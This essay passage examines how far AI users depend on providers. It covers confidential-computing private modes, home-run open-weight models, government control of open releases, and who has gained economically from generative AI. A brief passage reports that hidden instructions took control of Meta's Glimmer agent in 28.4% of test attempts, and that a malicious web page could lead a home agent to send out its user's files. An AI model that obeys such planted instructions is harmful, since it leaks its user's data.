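Switching providers also doesn't erase what a user told her old one. Police can still ask for her conversations as long as the company keeps them.

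## Whether private modes and home-run models remove the dependence

A provider can't hand over conversations it can't read. For this reason, Zuckerberg wants personal agents to have a fully private mode, and in September Meta promised to add one to Muse by the end of the year. Such a mode would protect a tenant's data, but the provider could still close her account. If she ran an open-weight model on her own computer instead, no provider could shut it off, but it would be weaker and would need other companies' services for much of its work.

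### How a private mode works

For now, Muse users have to trust Meta not to look inside their virtual machines. Company policy forbids it, but Meta vice president David Singleton has said it is technically possible, SiliconANGLE reports. In the planned private version, only the user will hold the key that decrypts the machine.

Ordinary encryption isn't enough, because a computer normally has to decrypt data before it can work on it. *Confidential computing* uses special processors that keep data hidden even from the computer's owner and can prove which software they are running. Meta (2025) explained the steps for a WhatsApp feature that uses AI to summarise a user's messages:

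1. The user's phone gets an anonymous credential, which proves that it is running the real WhatsApp without identifying the user.
2. The phone connects to Meta through another company's relay, which hides its internet address from Meta.
3. Meta's server sends the phone a signed fingerprint of its software. The phone checks this against a log that a third party keeps, and sends no messages unless it finds a match.
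4. The phone encrypts the messages with a temporary key that only it and the sealed part of the server have.
5. An AI model reads the messages inside the sealed part and sends back an encrypted summary. The server keeps no copy.

If this works, police with a warrant get nothing readable from Meta. A government could order Meta to install software that copies messages, but that software would have a different fingerprint. Phones would not connect unless Meta added that fingerprint to the log, where researchers might notice it.

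Such systems are hard to build correctly. The security firm Trail of Bits checked the WhatsApp system before its launch, and its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them serious. For example, the server loaded some configuration files after taking the fingerprint. A Meta insider could have used those files to add code that recorded every message, and phones would still have accepted the server. Meta fixed this, and the problems it chose to leave were minor. The processors still don't fully protect against someone who can tamper with the hardware, and Meta controls the buildings that house it.

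Private chat with an AI is already a mass-market product. Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* reports that Meta announced a sealed chat mode on May 13, 2026. An agent is harder to seal because it has to remember a tenant's case for months and act for her. Sheasha's *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) explains that Muse's virtual machine sends some data elsewhere to run the AI model and monitor the system. The private version will therefore protect the tenant's questions only if the computers that run the model are sealed too. And when her agent emails a neighbour about a rent strike, the email company gets a copy that police can request.

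Every step also depends on Meta. It could stop issuing credentials or turn off its servers without reading anyone's messages. When Anthropic shut down Fable 5 in June, it didn't need to know what any user had asked. A Muse user would hold the key to a machine in Meta's cloud, but the key would be useless if Meta deleted the machine. Meta could also replace the AI model, and a public log might show that the software had changed, but not that the new model gave more cautious advice about rent strikes.

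### What a home computer can run

The best open-weight models are several months behind the best models that companies sell. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026 on an index that combines many tests, slightly longer than in October 2025. Its *Open-weight models* lists newer results for particular skills, with a lag of about seven months in visual and spatial reasoning in September and six to seven months in hacking in October.

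The lag may be longer in everyday use. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds open models 4–6 months behind on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on a public test, so private tests are probably a better guide to how it will handle a new problem.

These figures describe the largest open models, which few people can run at home. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even compressed to half a byte each, those parameters would need 1,400 gigabytes of memory, almost three times what the largest machine in the table below has. The speeds come from *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* and *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026).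 The prices are approximate launch or 2025 prices.

| Machine | Price | Model | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | $1,000 | Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters) | 37 seconds per answer |
| PC with an Nvidia RTX 5090 | Up to $2,500 for the graphics card alone | Muse Glimmer (30 billion) | 75–233 tokens per second |
| Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory | $9,500 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | 150 seconds per answer |

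The graphics card alone costs as much as ten years of a $20-a-month subscription. Electricity adds only about $5 a month if the card draws 500 watts for two hours a day, which uses 30 kilowatt-hours a month at 17 cents each.

A tenants' association of 120 households could share the Mac Studio for about $79 per household. But if it answers one question every 150 seconds, it can answer only 576 a day, or about five per household. On the same test, Kimi K2.5 answered 76 percent of the questions correctly on the Mac, while three commercial cloud models scored 83 to 89 percent and took less than a minute per question.

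The association could also rent a computer to run an open model. American companies already host Chinese models such as Kimi K2.5, so if one host closed the association's account, the association could move to another and keep the same model. However, the host might be able to read the association's data, and a government could pressure every host in the country.

A home computer can also become more useful after its owner buys it, because newer models can do more with the same memory. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the best model that could run on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory scored 10 on one index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026.

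### Good answers and long tasks

Small models already answer most ordinary questions well. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 of them on a million single questions, and the models could handle 88.7 percent if the user always picked the best model for each question. In ordinary chat, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b matched or beat a larger open model 89 percent of the time. The gap was wider on graduate-level questions, where the best local model got 50.5 percent right and the best commercial model got 66.5 percent.

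Long tasks are harder because mistakes add up. Suppose a home model gets each step right 95 percent of the time and a commercial model 99 percent. They look almost equally good on a single question, but if a job has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, the home model succeeds 36 percent of the time and the commercial one 82 percent. Real agents can catch some of their own mistakes, so the actual gap may be smaller.

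Kimi K3 shows a similar pattern. It ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a general comparison of text answers, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But British and American government testers found it well below the newest commercial models at hacking, including writing code to exploit software flaws (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Other open models fall slightly further behind on long hacking tasks than on short ones, according to Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026).

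*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that two of the largest open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, the latter from the Chinese company Z.ai, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. A tenant with a gaming PC can't run either of them at home, but Meta built its much smaller Glimmer model for agent work. Glimmer scored 94.7 percent on a mathematics competition and 23.5 percent on a set of banking tasks. The tests differ in difficulty, but she should probably check its work before letting it handle her banking.

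A home agent can also leak its user's data. In one of Meta's tests, 28.4 percent of attempts to take control of Glimmer with hidden instructions succeeded. Muse in the cloud has a separate system that checks everything the agent tries to send over the internet. A home user has to set up such protection herself, or a malicious web page might get her agent to send out files that no provider has ever seen.

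### What remains outside the user's control

Owning the model gives a user control over only one of the things her assistant needs.

| What she needs | Who can withhold it | What she can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Manufacturers, and governments through export controls | Use her old machine until it breaks |
| Electricity | The power company | Use a battery or solar panel |
| Internet access | Internet companies and governments | Use the model with files she has saved |
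| App stores | Apple and Google | Install software on a PC from another source |
| Payment | Banks and card companies | Pay in cash |
| Email, shops and court websites | Whoever runs them | Phone, write or go in person |

Meta doesn't control all of these either. Muse pays through a Stripe service, and Meta worked with other companies to connect Muse to their services. An agent that a tenant runs at home needs similar access, and a website that blocks agents can block hers wherever it runs.

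In an internet shutdown like Iran's in January 2026, cloud assistants would stop working. A woman with Glimmer running locally on her laptop could still use it to translate a leaflet, search the laws and maps she had saved, or ask how to treat a wound. If the laptop has a 100-watt-hour battery and draws 100 watts while the model writes, the model could write for an hour on one charge. At the speed Meta measured on one Apple laptop, it would produce around 100,000 words in that time, though many of them would be its reasoning rather than its answers.

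She couldn't use her assistant to find out where the police were or whether a rumour was true. Glimmer's knowledge ends on January 4, 2026, so it would have no information about the past 11 months unless she had saved the news. She would have to hand out her leaflets in person or pass messages between nearby phones. She could still get advice from the assistant, but it would be of little use for coordinating thousands of strangers, which is what the authorities usually want to prevent. Most people would also have only a phone, and Qwen3-4B on the iPhone got just 38 percent of a mixed set of questions right.

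### Who releases open models and who could stop them

Chinese companies now publish the strongest open models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, while American companies publish smaller ones, such as Glimmer and Google's Gemma. In October, Epoch AI described one reason a government might want to stop such releases: GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

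The United States has mostly encouraged open models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported them, and the government's review of new models before release excludes them. American export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can freely download. Officials could still pressure an American company before it published a model, as they did with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6.

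American authorities have much less power over Chinese companies. American testers could examine Kimi K3 before its open release, but they had no authority to forbid it. The United States can restrict the chips that Chinese companies train on, and Congress could ban American businesses from hosting or using Chinese models. Such a ban would probably affect businesses more than a tenant with a copy at home. Zuckerberg opposes restrictions on foreign open models because he thinks they would leave people with worse, more centralised AI.

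China has encouraged open models, which have won its companies users around the world. But those companies depend on the government's consent, so the government could probably stop further releases with an order or a private warning. People who use open models to escape American control therefore depend on the Chinese government to keep allowing new releases.

The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some documentation rules unless they pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, a little over half the threshold, but the much larger Kimi K3 may have exceeded it. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, and it can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

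A recall wouldn't reach most copies. The smaller version of Glimmer is a 17-gigabyte file that fits on a cheap memory stick, and its licence lets anyone copy and change it. A government could make keeping the file a crime, but it would have to search people's computers to enforce the law. Nobody can secretly change the copy on a tenant's computer, so a new government policy on what AI may say wouldn't affect that copy.

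But a saved copy doesn't improve by itself. If companies stopped releasing open models today, a copy that is now six months behind would be two and a half years behind by the end of 2028. It could still check whether an eviction notice gives a tenant enough time, as long as the tenant gave it the current law. But it would do steadily worse in a long negotiation with a company that kept buying newer models.

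### The comparison with personal computers

People who expect AI to run at home often point to the history of computing. In the mainframe era, users worked at terminals that relied on a large central machine. Personal computers then gave them their own processing power, and industries grew to supply the software they wanted. In *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, Ahn (2026) expects AI to follow a similar path, with assistants that learn about users from data that never leaves the users' devices.

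Saad-Falcon and colleagues point out that personal computers succeeded once they were good enough for what people wanted and ran on a reasonable amount of power, without having to outperform mainframes. Local AI is improving quickly by this standard. Its accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, is less confident. In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, July 2026), he recalled the Californian "hardware hackers" of the 1970s. While many on the left hated computers as tools of big business and the military, the hackers believed that small, cheap machines could free people from central control. Their movement led to the Apple II, one of the first successful home computers.

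The hackers' machines were getting smaller, but Barak thinks AI is moving in the opposite direction. Developers make models more intelligent by using more computing power, data and electricity, which leads to larger data centres. He worries that the few organisations able to afford them could keep most of the economic value, and that concentrated power may be the "default path". He doesn't think this is inevitable, since people and legislators can choose to give up some efficiency for more individual freedom.

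He is right that size matters, but the comparison fails in other ways. An Apple II owner could write her own software, but a gaming PC owner can adapt a model and can't train a strong one from scratch. She relies on companies that spend huge sums on training and give the result away. Ahn accepts that companies will keep training the core models centrally, and Moonshot or Meta could stop publishing theirs whenever it no longer suited them.

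Sharing hardware also saves more with AI. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a data-centre chip used 12 to 20 times less energy per question when it handled 64 questions at once instead of one. A home user usually asks one question at a time and so misses this saving. Even if home chips keep improving, the same model may stay cheaper to run in a data centre.

Finally, whether an AI assistant is good enough can depend on what AI others have. If a family uses one to negotiate with its bank over a missed mortgage payment, the assistant may become less useful when the bank gets a better one. Personal computers were different in this respect. A family that used a spreadsheet for its budget in 1985 lost nothing when its bank bought a faster mainframe.

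## Who has gained from generative AI so far

In 2025 Karpathy thought ChatGPT was changing far more for individuals than for companies or governments. Economists have since estimated how much Americans benefit from generative AI, which produces text, images or code. There are also new figures on businesses, workers and the owners of AI companies. By these estimates, users have gained a lot, but much of what they gained is hard to use against a landlord or a government.

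### What users would want for giving up AI

*Consumer surplus* is the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. If a woman would pay up to $30 a month for a chatbot and gets it free, her surplus is $30 a month. Consumer surplus barely appears in official statistics, which mostly count what people pay. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues estimated it in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026) by asking American users how much money they would want to go without AI.

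The researchers analysed online answers from 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026, matched to the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, for a certain sum. A computer picked the sum at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. Each person saw only one offer, so the researchers compared people who saw different offers to learn how many more would accept as the money increased. They then fitted a curve to the answers:

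chance of accepting p dollars = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

α and β are numbers chosen to match the answers as closely as possible. The researchers used the curve in three steps:

1. They found the median, which is the offer that half of users would accept. It equals e^(−α ÷ β).
2. They found the mean by going up from $0 to $500 and adding, for each extra dollar, the share of users who would still refuse.
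3. They multiplied the mean by the number of users and by 12 months.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI | 48% | 56% |
| Number of users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the estimate, put the total at $183 billion by July 2026. The growth since March came from new users, while the average user valued AI slightly less than before.

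The mean is more than ten times the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. For example, if ten users wanted $1, $2, $4, $7, $11, $12, $100, $250, $360 and $500, their median would be $11.50 and their mean $124.70, almost the same as in the March survey, and the top three would account for 89 percent of the total. In the real survey, 12 percent of respondents refused even $500. The calculation ignores any value above that, so if those people would have wanted $1,000, the mean would be about $60 higher.

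The mean is the right figure for calculating the total, but the median better represents an ordinary user. The median user gets $11.48 of value a month, or about $138 a year, compared with a mean of $1,494 a year. The median is growing quickly, and was only 52 cents a month in a small survey in December 2024.

The median value that regular users placed on AI was about $37 a month higher than the median for infrequent users, and the median for people who use AI for work was about $9 higher than for those who don't. Income made little difference, and a college degree made no clear difference. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes AI will help people without money or education, but the survey covered only users, and 44 percent of working-age adults did not use generative AI at all in March.

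### How far to trust the estimate

Nobody in the survey had to give up AI, and people may answer differently when no money changes hands. They also tend to want more for giving something up than they would pay to get it. Someone who refuses $100 to go without ChatGPT for a month may also refuse to pay $20 for it.

Few Americans pay for generative AI. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) examined card payments by 174 million consumers and found that 2.9 percent paid for at least one of four major AI services in April 2026. But in the surplus survey, a quarter of users said they had a paid subscription, which would be about 14 percent of working-age adults. Some had subscriptions through work, and others may have paid for services outside the four. People who answer online surveys may also be keener on technology than most, in which case the survey's estimate of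 surplus is too high for the country as a whole.

Adding up individual answers can also exaggerate what users gain as a group. Almost half the respondents used AI for work. A copywriter might want $200 to give up AI while her colleagues keep it, but much less if they gave it up too, because part of its value to her is keeping up with them.

If these problems made the March estimate three times too high, users would still be gaining about $57 billion a year.

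### Users' gains and AI companies' revenue

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that users get most of the benefit from AI tools. They compare the $172 billion with $14.2 billion in revenue, a ratio of about 12 to 1. The revenue figure covers the whole world, which makes the ratio conservative in that respect. But the figure is a forecast for 2025, and they describe it as consumer revenue only, which leaves out what businesses pay.

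AI companies earn much of their revenue from business customers. Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumers supplied about 60 percent of OpenAI's revenue and about 20 percent of Anthropic's at the beginning of 2026. If the whole industry had OpenAI's mix of customers, $14.2 billion from consumers would imply total revenue of about $24 billion. With Anthropic's mix, the total would be $71 billion, and the ratio of users' surplus to revenue would fall from 12 to 2.4. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve economists, reports that the companies that make AI models have also grown extremely fast. Total revenue for 2026 is therefore probably much closer to users' surplus than the original comparison suggests.

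Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) reports an earlier comparison that used a broader measure of revenue. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated Americans' consumer surplus from generative AI at $97 billion for 2024, about 14 times the roughly $7 billion that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned from it in the United States. However, the comparison dates from before businesses became such large customers.

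Revenue is also a poor measure of what AI companies have gained, since some, such as OpenAI, still spend far more than they take in. And businesses that buy AI presumably get more from it than they pay, a benefit that a survey of individuals mostly leaves out. So the claim that users gain more than AI companies may hold even when their gains are compared with total revenue. That would be normal for a new technology, since the economist William Nordhaus found that innovators kept only around 3 percent of the benefits of major technologies in the second half of the twentieth century.

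Competition should help users keep their gains. Egan and colleagues found that only 20 to 45 percent of paying customers stay with the same AI company for a year, and that more switch when a major new model comes out. They expect consumers to keep a large share of the surplus unless one company's models become clearly better than the rest.

### Why surplus is not leverage

If the 120 tenants planning a rent strike were all average AI users by the March estimate, together they would get about $179,000 of consumer surplus a year. If they were all median users, they would get about $16,500. They can't spend this surplus or pool it into a fund, whereas with $179,000 in cash they could hire a lawyer and pay rent for families who lost their homes.

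Tenants can put pressure on a landlord by withholding rent, but not by giving up ChatGPT, because he loses nothing when they stop using it. The only company that might be affected is OpenAI, and it loses very little when a free user leaves.

A large surplus can make a user vulnerable. Someone who would want $500 to go without AI for a month has a lot to lose if her access ends, so whoever can end it has leverage over her. That leverage is weaker while she can switch to another provider, because she would then lose less than in the survey, which asked about losing every AI tool at once.

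People who expect more from personal assistants can reply that free time and knowledge are real resources. If AI saves each of the 120 tenants two hours a week, together they gain 240 hours, as much as six full-time workers put in. Even if they spend only a tenth of that time on the strike, they have 24 hours a week for calls and meetings. A tenant who learns from an assistant that her landlord missed a legal deadline also keeps that knowledge and can share it with her neighbours.

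Part of the surplus may also be money. A mother who would have paid a tutor $60 keeps that money when a free chatbot teaches her son instead. If she could never have afforded a tutor, her son still learns more, but she has no extra cash. The survey results don't separate these cases. An hour of amusing conversation also counts as much as an hour of legal help if a user would want the same compensation for losing either.

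This is a good reply, because organising takes time and knowledge. But a user has to spend the time she saves on something that affects her opponent. In the March survey, 84 percent of users looked for information with AI and 55 percent wanted practical guidance, while 22 percent used it for self-expression, which includes small talk and games. None of these figures measures how many users went on to challenge a bill or join a campaign. Consumer surplus is therefore good evidence that AI has improved people's lives, but weak evidence that it has made them harder for governments and companies to ignore.

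### Which businesses use AI

A business can use its gains more directly, because it receives them as money. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a detailed Census Bureau survey of American firms. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or accounting. When firms are weighted by number of employees, the figure rises to 32 percent.

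The share of workers employed at firms that use AI is higher than the share of firms that use it, because large firms are more likely to use it. For example, if nine shops have 10 employees each, one company has 210, and only the company uses AI, then 10 percent of the firms use AI but 70 percent of the workers are employed at a firm that does. In the Census survey, adoption was highest among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, where 50 to 60 percent used AI.

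Other surveys give much higher numbers. Allen compares several from the end of 2025.

| Survey | Who answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (Census Bureau) | Firms of all sizes | 18% of firms use AI |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | 41% of workers use generative AI at work |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | 54% of workers are at firms that use language models |
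| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | 78% of workers are at firms that use some kind of AI |

Allen thinks the main reason is that some surveys count firms and others count workers. About 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they provide only 27 percent of jobs. Fewer than 1 percent of firms have 250 or more employees, but they provide 56 percent of jobs. A survey of firms therefore mostly reaches small businesses, while a survey of workers mostly reaches people at larger ones.

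Survey wording probably matters too. Someone filling in the Census form may not know that an employee occasionally asks ChatGPT to tidy up an email, or may not count it as AI use. Senior executives may feel pressure to say their company uses AI. Even the workers' figure includes a lot of light use, since only 12 percent of workers used generative AI every day.

Large U.S. firms moved further ahead in AI use between December 2025 and early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. By the end of the period, 37 percent of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with less than 20 percent of those with four or fewer.

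The adoption figures don't support the idea that AI was spreading fastest among the smallest businesses, but they cover only five months and don't measure how much a firm relies on AI. Allen also notes that other researchers have generally found young firms, which tend to be small, to be active users.

Employees sometimes use AI when their firm does not. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used it for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, more than the 18 percent that had adopted it for a business function. An employee who uses AI to finish a report an hour early without telling anyone may get to keep the hour, but once her employer adopts the same tool, he may expect her to produce more in the same time.

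### Whether AI raises profits

Bonney and colleagues found a robust link between a firm's commercial performance and how widely it had integrated AI, including how many purposes it used AI for and how much it had invested in changing its operations. This doesn't prove that AI caused the success, because a firm with rising sales can afford new software, and one with good managers may be better at both selling and adopting AI. The trial in which startups learned how others had reorganised their work around AI is stronger evidence of cause and effect, but it covered only high-growth startups.

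In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at American firms, who reported that AI had raised productivity and expected further gains. The measured gains were smaller than the executives perceived. They came mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cost cutting.

If that pattern lasts, AI could raise profits without making firms much less dependent on their workers, since a company that sells more may need more people. But Bonney and colleagues found that firms that used AI in more business functions and invested more in it were more likely to report cutting jobs because of it. After accounting for these factors, they found no clear link between job cuts and workers' own use of AI for tasks. Companies may therefore save on labour mainly by redesigning how they operate, which managers decide rather than employees.

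So far AI's effect on the whole economy has been too small to measure confidently. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June, judge that AI has had a small effect on productivity, and that the recent improvement in productivity probably began before generative AI spread. But in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas sees signs of AI gains in official figures by March 2026.

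Later figures slightly support Imas's view. In the third quarter, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). But quarterly figures vary a lot, and over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose 2.4 percent, only slightly above the average of 2.2 percent a year since 1947.

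### Workers' share of income

The *labour share* is the part of national income paid to workers as wages and benefits. In the American business sector outside farming, it fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. A broader measure covers the whole economy and counts only employees' pay and benefits. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that this measure was 49.6 percent in the same quarter, and that 2026 may become the first year below half since records began in 1929.

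Workers' share of income can shrink even as their pay rises. After inflation, hourly pay rose 0.7 percent over the year, but domestic corporate profits before tax grew much faster, rising 23.4 percent in the third quarter.

Most of the decline in the US business-sector labour share happened before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, too early for generative AI to have caused it. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that the share was 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 and had mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. The latest figure is only 1.3 points below that range, and other causes could explain that gap too.

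Economists disagree about what caused the long decline in the labour share. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) lists weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how businesses record their income. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, thinks recent profits owe more to a decade of older automation, careful hiring and capital spending than to AI, though he expects AI to concentrate gains further. In the 1990s, a few technology companies also gained first, but cheaper software then spread through the economy and wages rose. Daco thinks the labour share could fall below 50 percent if the gains stay with a small number of firms.

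Workers' possible losses from AI are large compared with what users have gained. The American economy produces about $33 trillion a year, so a fall of one percentage point in workers' share of all income would move about $330 billion a year from pay to other kinds of income. The latest estimate of AI users' surplus, $183 billion, is little more than half that amount. If AI eventually lowered workers' share by several points, many workers could lose more in pay than they gained from free chatbots, unless faster growth made up the difference.

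### Jobs lost and jobs created

In the Census survey, only 2 percent of firms said AI had led them to reduce employment. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, also saw "relatively little displacement" by November, but saw signs that AI was replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors. Carollo and colleagues likewise found effects on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations.

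Employers' explanations for layoffs are unreliable. A company that hired too many people may blame AI because that sounds modern, while another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of a backlash. Layoff counts also miss jobs that are never created. If a law firm stops hiring graduates because AI can summarise documents, nobody there loses a job, but graduates have one less place to apply. And 2 percent of firms could mean few workers or many, depending on how large those firms are and what share of their staff they lay off.

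Rinehart told the US Senate that the workers AI is most likely to replace are not the ones who benefit from working with it. For example, a senior engineer may earn more because AI makes her faster, while the trainee who used to write her simpler code gets no job offer.

Some workers have gained from the construction of data centres. In September the economist Paul Krugman called AI a technology "of, by and for oligarchs" that created few jobs for the money spent. He pointed to flat spending on business construction and to research showing that building work makes up only about a third of a data centre's cost. Noah Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, replied that construction employment had risen since late 2022, especially in the trades that data centres need, and that construction workers' pay had risen faster than prices.

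Smith is right to look at employment if the question is about jobs, though some of the increase may have happened without AI. Electricians on these sites also have traditional leverage, since a strike would delay a very expensive building, but they will lose much of it when the building is finished.

Other people have paid for the boom through higher prices, without choosing to. Demand from data centres has made memory chips and other parts more expensive, and Carollo and colleagues estimate that AI raised overall inflation. A family that never uses a chatbot may therefore pay more for a laptop.

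### What the owners have gained

The owners of AI companies have gained because investors expect large profits later. Allen notes that in October 2025, OpenAI's employees could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Anthropic's valuation had reached $965 billion by the time of the Fable 5 shutdown. These companies would be worth little without AI, so AI plainly caused these gains, unlike most of the fall in the labour share.

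Company shares are much closer to money than consumer surplus is, although their value can fall and most owners couldn't sell all their shares at once without lowering the price. Somebody who owns 1 percent of a company worth $500 billion has $5 billion on paper. If she sells a tenth of her shares, she has $500 million before tax, which could pay for political campaigns, newspapers or a thousand lawyers. She can also borrow against her shares, and they may give her a vote on what the company does. A chatbot's users can't sell or borrow against the benefit they get from it, and using it gives them no vote.

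These gains also depend on someone paying more in future. For investors to earn 8 percent a year on $500 billion, OpenAI would eventually have to make about $40 billion in annual profit. If Egan and colleagues are right that competition will keep consumer prices low, most of that would have to come from businesses, which may pay for AI partly with what they save on wages. If profits fall short, the investors have paid too much, and some of the owners' gains will disappear.

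Barr described two possible outcomes. AI could become a cheap commodity like the internet and give small businesses skills and information they never had before. Or a handful of companies could dominate it, so that more of the country's income would go to their owners and the labour share would keep falling. Users might have a large consumer surplus in both cases, but in the second, employers would depend less on users' work and governments less on their taxes.

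| Measure | What it shows | Who gains | Whether they can use the gain to put pressure on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus, $183 billion a year | What users would want for giving up AI | Users, especially frequent ones | Only if they save money, or use their time and knowledge to act |
| AI use, 18% of firms, or 32% weighted by employment | How many firms use AI at all | Probably larger firms more than small ones | Only if it raises profits or makes staff easier to replace |
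| Link between AI use and firm performance | Successful firms use AI more widely, for whatever reason | Firms that integrate AI, if it causes the success | Yes, since profit pays for lawyers, lobbyists and more AI |
| Job cuts because of AI, at 2% of firms | What employers report, leaving out people they never hired | Employers that save on wages | Yes, since they depend less on workers |
| Construction jobs | Demand for builders, partly from data centres | Skilled construction workers | Yes, by striking, until the buildings are finished |
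| Labour share, 52.7% | How business income is divided, mostly for reasons older than generative AI | Owners of businesses in general | Yes, since they receive the income as money |
| AI companies' valuations | The profits investors expect | Founders, investors and employees with shares | Yes, when they sell shares, borrow against them or vote |
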